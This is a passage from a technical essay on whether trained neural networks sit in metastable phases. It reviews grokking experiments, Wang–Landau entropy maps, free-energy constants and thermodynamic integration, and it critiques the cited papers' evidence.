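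In the one-feature model, SGD can lose a feature but cannot relearn it once its weights are small enough. If the three layers share the feature equally, each has a weight u, and s = u³. The data push u upward with a force of about 0.8·u², while weight decay pulls it down with a force of b·u. At b = 0.2 and u = 0.01, the pull is 25 times stronger than the push. The randomness of the batches changes only the size of the push, so a batch would have to make the push more than 25 times larger for u to grow. The required factor increases as u shrinks, and below some u no batch can reach it. SGD can lose a feature because it can happen to draw a long series of batches with no information about that feature, and weight decay then erases it.

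Such a series can be so unlikely that the jump practically never happens. To see jumps in a reasonable time, Wang and Jacot had to use a large learning rate and strong weight decay. On a 2 × 2 matrix with one entry missing, none of five three-layer networks jumped in 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

If SGD can only lose features, as in Wang and Jacot's result, its long-run distribution contains only networks of rank 1 or less, which are too simple for most data. If equilibrium is defined by that distribution, every useful solution of higher rank is metastable, and the engineer wants it to last. Wang and Jacot recommend stopping training before the rank has fallen too far.

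The result also seems to conflict with Ersoy and Wiesner, whose networks gained features. They list the paper in their references but don't discuss it. The conflict may arise because their learning rate of 0.08 and weight decay of 0.32 were too large for the theorem to apply. Added Gaussian noise would also allow upward jumps, since it doesn't vanish when u is small, but their networks had only SGD's own noise.

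#### When more noise means a longer wait

Extra noise can even slow a network down. In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a recurrent network with 78,000 weights to recall which value went with which key in a long sequence full of distractors. Accuracy stayed at chance for hundreds or thousands of steps and then rose abruptly.

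Aquino-Michaels trained 120 networks with five batch sizes and three learning rates, and modeled the rate at which they left the plateau. At a fixed noise level, the rate grew roughly as the cube of the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, it fell as the noise in each step grew, with an exponent of −1.65 (95% interval −2.1 to −1.2). Doubling the batch size made networks leave about three times as fast, although it halves the temperature in the thermal picture.

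These networks may not have been in a metastable phase. They had not yet learned to solve the task, and they may have been on a slope so gentle that noise obscured the signal. The same experiment can therefore help distinguish the two cases. With smaller batches, a network held by a barrier should leave sooner, while one following a gentle slope should leave later.

Raising the learning rate was also risky. At a learning rate of 0.01 and batch sizes of 16 or less, 23 of 24 runs became unstable and their accuracy fell below chance. An engineer should record such runs separately, because a network that has broken down has left its phase without entering another.

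Varying the batch size and the learning rate independently is a basic check on the method. If the thermal picture is right, runs with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size should have the same wait, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If they don't, a line fitted by varying only one of the two is little help in predicting the effect of varying the other.

### Swapping weights

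Physicists who study glasses face a similar problem, because a glass can take longer than any experiment to reach equilibrium. They sometimes swap the identities of particles in a simulation, so that the simulation can reach arrangements that ordinary motion would take too long to find. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to grokking by swapping weights within each layer of a network.

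They trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67 and averaged the results over 20 runs. Their method computes the fractal dimension of the weights' path, which is about 1 for a straight path and 2 for a random walk. When the dimension in a layer falls below 1.1, the method swaps the values of random pairs of weights in that layer, one pair for every 100 weights. It undoes the swap if the training loss exceeds its value at the start of training.

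The networks generalized after about 650 epochs with swapping, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with weight decay. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights also made the networks generalize earlier. The swapping runs used no weight decay, so the two sets of runs differ in more than the swaps. Chan and colleagues also tuned each method's settings for the fastest generalization.

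A swap is a very large disturbance. Unlike exchanging whole hidden units, it changes what the network computes, and the limit on the loss permits nearly as much damage as starting over. The faster generalization shows that a damaged memorizing network can easily reach the general solution, but not that a barrier was holding the original network in place, because a disturbance could also shorten a slow drift.

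Other measurements by Chan and colleagues look more like a drift, but they don't show whether a barrier exists. After the networks memorized their examples, their weights moved less and less, along nearly straight paths, whereas a network moving randomly inside a basin would follow a winding path. These networks trained on all their examples at once, without random batches, and received only a tiny amount of added noise. Such training should produce nearly straight paths with or without a barrier.

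Chan and colleagues also made several copies of a network at a given epoch, added different noise to each copy, again with a standard deviation of only 0.00001, and continued training. Copies made at the start of training drifted apart, but copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time. The researchers compare this to aging in glasses, which respond more slowly the longer they have existed.

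A probe this weak tests only whether a network is stable against small disturbances, and a network in a metastable phase is stable against them too. Larger disturbances are more informative if the engineer applies them to networks in both phases. If networks with the general rule return to it after a swap, while memorizing networks switch to it, then the general phase is easier to reach from a disturbed state. But this measures how easily training reaches a phase, which can differ from the phase's share of the posterior.

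## Can two solutions be weighed against each other directly?

A phase's share of the posterior depends on its total volume, which can't be calculated from the LLC alone. Near a solution, the weights with excess loss below ε fill a volume of about c·ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. The SGLD estimator estimates λ but not the factor c, which contributes to the constant term of the free energy.

That constant can determine how two phases rank. Suppose two phases have the same loss, and 1,000 directions affect the loss in each, so both have an LLC of 500. If one phase is twice as sharply curved as the other in every direction, its volume is smaller by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, and its free energy is higher by about 347 units. Comparing the LLCs would not show this difference.

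The constant also depends on how many equivalent copies a solution has. A solution in which 512 hidden units compute different functions has 512! copies, one for each order of the units, which lowers its free energy by about 2,686. A simpler solution that uses only 100 of the units has 512!/412! copies, which lowers its free energy by about 613. With 2,244 training examples, the simpler solution would need an LLC about 270 lower to make up the difference. An LLC estimate covers the neighborhood of a single copy, so it doesn't include the effect of the number of copies either.

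### Wang–Landau sampling

Drawing networks at random and counting how many belong to each phase won't work, because a phase may fill a share of weight space as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In 2001 the physicists Wang and Landau published a method for measuring volumes that differ this much. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied it to networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, where the steps are easiest to follow:

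1. Sort all possible networks into bins by training accuracy and test accuracy, and give every bin a score S of zero.
2. Flip a few random weights and find the bin of the new network.
3. Accept the change with probability exp(S_old − S_new), or always if the new bin has the lower score.
4. Add a fixed amount to the score of the bin where the network now is.
5. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the bins, halve the amount, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when the amount is tiny.

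Without the scores, a random walk would spend time in each bin in proportion to its volume V. The scores change this to V·exp(−S), which is equal for all bins only if S = log V plus a constant. If three bins contain a thousand, a million and a billion networks, successive scores end up log(1000) ≈ 6.9 apart. *Density of states in neural networks* describes the early stage of such a run as pushing the sampler away from regions it has already visited.

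*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, a version of Wang–Landau sampling for continuous weights. The weights move like particles, and the slope of the score pushes them away from combinations of training loss and test accuracy that they have visited often. Friction and random kicks keep the particles at a constant temperature. Test accuracy changes in jumps and has no usable slope, so the paper replaces it with a smooth approximation. Because the sampler uses test accuracy, it needs the answers to the test questions.

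The result is a map of the entropy, the logarithm of the volume, for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Only differences in entropy are meaningful. Under a uniform prior, if one bin's entropy is 10 units higher than that of another bin with the same training loss, its posterior probability is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large. To compare bins with different losses, one first subtracts n × loss from each entropy. Within one phase whose lowest loss is close to zero, the entropy rises by λ for each unit of log loss, so the LLC is the slope of entropy against log loss and the missing constant is the intercept.

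### Is there a barrier between memorizing and generalizing?

Zhang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half the table for each of three operations modulo 67 and mapped its entropy.

| Operation | Ordinary training | Sampling steps | Largest-volume state at low training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | Groks | 60 million | Generalizes |
| x² + y | Groks after a longer delay | 80 million | Generalizes |
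| x³ + xy² + y | Never generalizes | 20 million | Does not generalize |

In the two tasks that showed grokking, training followed an L-shaped path across the map. Training loss fell while test accuracy stayed low, and then test accuracy rose while training loss stayed low. Zhang and colleagues found no barrier in entropy or loss along the rising part, but they did find a large gap between the path of ordinary training and the largest-volume states at the same loss. The memorizing network was therefore far from equilibrium, but the map showed no barrier that would keep it there. At low training loss, the solutions that generalize fill the larger volume, which fits Kozyrev's comparison of grokking to a chemical reaction driven by entropy.

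Power and colleagues' networks never learned the third operation, perhaps only because the training was too short. But the states with the largest volume on the map don't generalize either, so the memorizing network is probably in the equilibrium phase for this amount of data, and more training probably wouldn't help.

Zhang and colleagues then fixed the length of the weight vector at 30, which nearly eliminates grokking. Ordinary training ran close to the largest-volume states, and the sampler could no longer reach the states with severe memorization. So the ranking depends on the limits placed on the weights. In the main experiment, the sampler kept each layer's weights within a box, which amounts to a uniform prior rather than the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay.

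The maps take far more compute than training. A million sampling steps took about 100 GPU-hours, so the map for addition took about 6,000 GPU-hours. Training the same network for 10,000 steps takes about 12 minutes.

If no barrier exists, something else must explain the delay. Zhang and colleagues compare the memorizing network to a glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. After memorization, the gradients are small, so the network moves slowly toward the larger volume. But the paper also suggests that networks get stuck in poor local minima for lack of noise, and a local minimum has a barrier around it. Both explanations could be true if the barriers are small and numerous, since the map adds up all the networks in a bin and would not show such barriers.

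### What the map can hide

Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition because they found no barrier and the curve of the largest-volume states is smooth. Rubin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for a different network, where they found competing minima in the free energy.

A map of test accuracy can show no barrier even when there is one in weight space, because the map adds together the volumes of different kinds of network that have the same training loss and test accuracy. Hypothetically, a partly general network could score as badly as a memorizing one.

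| Test accuracy | Entropy of memorizing networks | Entropy of partly general networks | Entropy on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 20–40% | 90 | 105 | 105 |
| 40–60% | 80 | 115 | 115 |
| 60–80% | 70 | 125 | 125 |
| 80–100% | 60 | 135 | 135 |

The last column rises steadily. But if the only passage between the two kinds of network has an entropy of 60, a memorizing network has to reach a region e⁴⁰ times smaller than the one it occupies. It would be metastable, and the map would not show this.

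Separate runs of the sampler could reveal such a passage. If the sampler rarely crosses from one kind of network to the other, the runs should disagree for a long time about the entropy of the middle bins. Zhang and colleagues ran eight processes but averaged their maps every 100,000 steps, which erases any disagreement. Publishing the eight maps separately would be a useful check.

Bi and colleagues object to test accuracy more generally, arguing that it can't serve as an order parameter because it measures the network's output and not the organization of its internal activations. They instead used the variance along the strongest directions of activity. Zhang and colleagues report that they repeated their analysis with test loss and again found no barrier. Test loss is a finer-grained measure, but it also measures only the output. A map with Bi and colleagues' order parameter as its second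 axis would test the objection directly.

The amount of training data also matters. Bi and colleagues placed the transition for addition at a training fraction of about 0.4, and somewhat higher for subtraction and multiplication. Zhang and colleagues used 0.5. In a first-order transition, the barrier is most visible near the point where the two phases tie. In the one-feature model with weight decay, it shrank from 0.022 at the tie to 0.0008 well away from it. The networks on the map may therefore have been too far into the generalizing side for a barrier to be visible. The two teams used different transformers, so the tie could lie elsewhere in Zhang and colleagues' set-up. A map at several training fractions would settle whether the networks were too far from it.

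The smooth curve is weaker evidence than the missing barrier. As ice melts, the share of liquid water grows smoothly with the energy absorbed and jumps only when plotted against temperature. Training loss corresponds to energy on the map, so one would expect a smooth curve even from a first-order transition, provided the two phases can coexist in one network. They can in Rubin and colleagues' theory, where some neurons align with the teacher while others don't.

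### Trained networks are often out of equilibrium

Pakman and colleagues found a gap between trained and largest-volume networks as well, but in the opposite direction. They classified images of handwritten digits and clothing with binary networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. Among networks that fit every training example, they compared the test accuracy with the largest volume to the accuracy that gradient training reached. These are the figures for their smallest network on the digits:

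| Training examples | Largest-volume state | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |

The gap shrank with more data in most of the comparisons. Each of the larger runs took 274 to 645 hours on several GPUs.

Moving these networks to the largest-volume state would lower their test accuracy, so an engineer would want to keep them out of equilibrium. The same is true of the binary perceptron, where the useful solutions are also rare. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports the reverse for a small network, whose trained versions had much lower test accuracy than the equilibrium state at the same training loss. Which state has the higher test accuracy evidently depends on the task, the network and the amount of data.

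A difference in volume between two solutions, whichever is larger, also doesn't show how long the network will stay in either one. If ordinary training regularly stops at solutions that don't have the largest volume, being at one isn't by itself a sign that the network is about to leave it.

### Learning new data as a probe

Two networks can both have perfect test accuracy and still occupy regions of very different volume. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference has consequences. They ran Wang–Landau molecular dynamics for 120 million steps on a transformer with about 215,000 weights that performs addition modulo 67. From the largest-volume states, they picked one with perfect test accuracy and compared it with a network that AdamW had trained to the same accuracy. They fixed the length of both weight vectors at 30.

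They then extended both networks' vocabularies and trained them on the original examples plus 500 new ones until both networks had memorized every example. The new examples came in three versions, which differed in how closely they resembled the original task.

| New examples | Original test accuracy, AdamW network | Original test accuracy, largest-volume network |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | About 75% | About 95% |
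| x² + y modulo 37 | About 84% | Above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | About 97% | About 100% |

Both networks still fitted the original training examples perfectly, so the AdamW network had lost part of the general rule with no drop in training accuracy. The largest-volume network kept more of the rule even though most of its weights moved further, as one would expect from a solution with more room around it.

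The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues repeated the new training with ten seeds, but always from the same two starting networks, so the results don't show how much one AdamW network differs from another. The figure for the random-answer condition is also inconsistent, at 98% in the introduction but 95% in the abstract and results.

The two networks also started with different training losses, about 0.37 for the largest-volume network and 0.14 for the AdamW one. A network with a higher loss on the original examples gets a stronger push from them during the new training, which may have helped the largest-volume network keep the rule. The difference in loss also affects the ranking, because over 2,244 examples it adds up to about 520 units of n × loss in the AdamW network's favor. The largest-volume network is therefore at equilibrium for its own loss but not necessarily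 for the posterior. The experiment also fixed the length of the weights, so its results don't apply directly to networks whose weights can shrink.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the robustness to richer features. They measured the effective rank of each weight matrix, roughly the number of directions it uses, and found much higher values in the largest-volume network. For the query weights in the attention layer, the effective rank was 96.8, compared with 2.2. But a 128 × 128 matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 103. The sampler adds random noise to every weight, so the high rank may mostly be noise in directions the task doesn't use. The high rank is still consistent with a large volume, but it is weak evidence for richer features.

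#### Could the probe detect metastability?

An engineer could train a copy of the finished network on a few hundred irrelevant examples and watch its accuracy on the original task. This test would be attractive if it worked, because it takes at most a few thousand training steps and doesn't require a known rival phase.

A drop shows that the solution is fragile, but a fragile solution isn't necessarily metastable. The new examples change the loss, so the network may leave a phase that was in equilibrium for the original data. A metastable network can also be robust if a high barrier surrounds it. The size of the drop depends on the new examples. It ranged from 3 to 25 points for the same AdamW network, so no particular size of drop identifies a metastable network.

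The engineer could learn more by removing the new examples after the network has memorized them, then resuming the original training. If the original accuracy soon recovers, the network probably stayed in or near its old phase. If the network settles into different behavior, the disturbance has moved it to another phase, which the engineer can then rank against the old one. It would also help to run the probe on networks whose status is already clear, such as the memorizing networks in a grokking run, since both starting networks in the 2026 experiment had already learned the rule.

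### Does the free energy predict when a network will switch?

If an engineer has ranked two phases correctly, the size of the free energy gap between them might also indicate how soon the network will move from one to the other. Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested the hypothesis that the logarithm of the time to grok depends linearly on the change in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing network, calculated from the loss and the LLC.

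Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those 168, networks with a larger change in free energy had a slightly shorter waiting time, though the fit had a low R². Lakkapragada counts this downward slope as support, but the formula as printed gives an upward slope for any positive temperature.

In a second experiment, with 60 toy autoencoders, the direction of the slope depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

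The calculation couldn't have been used as a forecast, because it uses the network's LLC after grokking. It also leaves out the 332 networks that never grokked during the run, which are the ones an engineer would most want to know about.

A deeper problem with the hypothesis is that, under the escape law, the time to leave a phase depends on the height of the barrier, not on the drop beyond it. This is why diamond lasts even though graphite is more stable. Lakkapragada lists a principled way to estimate the barrier between two phases as an open problem.

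### Thermodynamic integration

Chemists can also compare two states without mapping everything in between, by using thermodynamic integration. This method connects the states by a series of intermediate distributions, measures the change in free energy at each step, and adds up the changes. The total is the free energy difference between the two states, including the constant, as *RNE* (2025), a paper on generative models, defines it.

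Máté, Fleuret and Bereau (2024) explain in *Neural Thermodynamic Integration* that thermodynamic integration takes a lot of computation because it needs samples from many intermediate distributions, and neighboring distributions have to overlap. They trained a neural network to stand in for the intermediate stages, so that they needed only one reference simulation. They tested this on a simple model fluid, and the free energy they calculated was the fluid's, not the network's.

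The same idea could work on a network's own weights, using the spring in the LLC sampler. Run the sampler at β = 1 with the prior included in the loss, and let r² be the squared distance from the trained weights. Increasing the stiffness γ by a small amount raises the free energy by half the average of r² times that amount. When the spring is extremely stiff, the sampler fills a tiny Gaussian ball of the same volume in both phases. The two balls cancel, leaving

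F_A − F_B = n·(L_A − L_B) − ½ ∫ (average r² in A − average r² in B) dγ

The integral runs from the loosest spring that keeps the sampler in each phase to the extremely stiff one. For the two phases with equal LLCs at the start of this section, it gives the missing 347 units, provided the loosest spring is weak compared with the curvature.

The procedure needs only the average distance at each stiffness, which the sampler can record without extra computation. But that average must be very precise. With 215,000 weights, averaging 1,000 independent samples leaves an error of about 10 units for each factor of e (about 2.7) in γ. If the sampler's steps are slightly too large, a systematic error of 0.1% in r² adds an error of up to about 100 units over the same range, though part of it cancels between the phases. The engineer also has to add the logarithm of the number of equivalent copies by hand.

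The weakly localized end of the integral is the hardest part, for the same reasons that varying the localization strength is hard. The sampler may leave the phase, so that the integral mixes two phases, or it may need a very long run to explore the flat directions.

### Finding and recognizing the rival

Thermodynamic integration starts from the trained weights of both phases, so it can't reveal a phase that nobody has found. Wang–Landau sampling can reach a phase that no training run has visited, but only if we choose an axis along which that phase differs from the others. Choosing one is easy for modular addition, because we can compute the right answer to every held-out sum. For a language model, it is much less clear which axis to choose.

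Both networks in *The Grokked Illusion* had perfect test accuracy, so a map of training loss and test accuracy can't separate them at any given loss. An engineer who suspects that a network relies on a shortcut needs an axis that measures accuracy on inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, and has to think of those inputs first.
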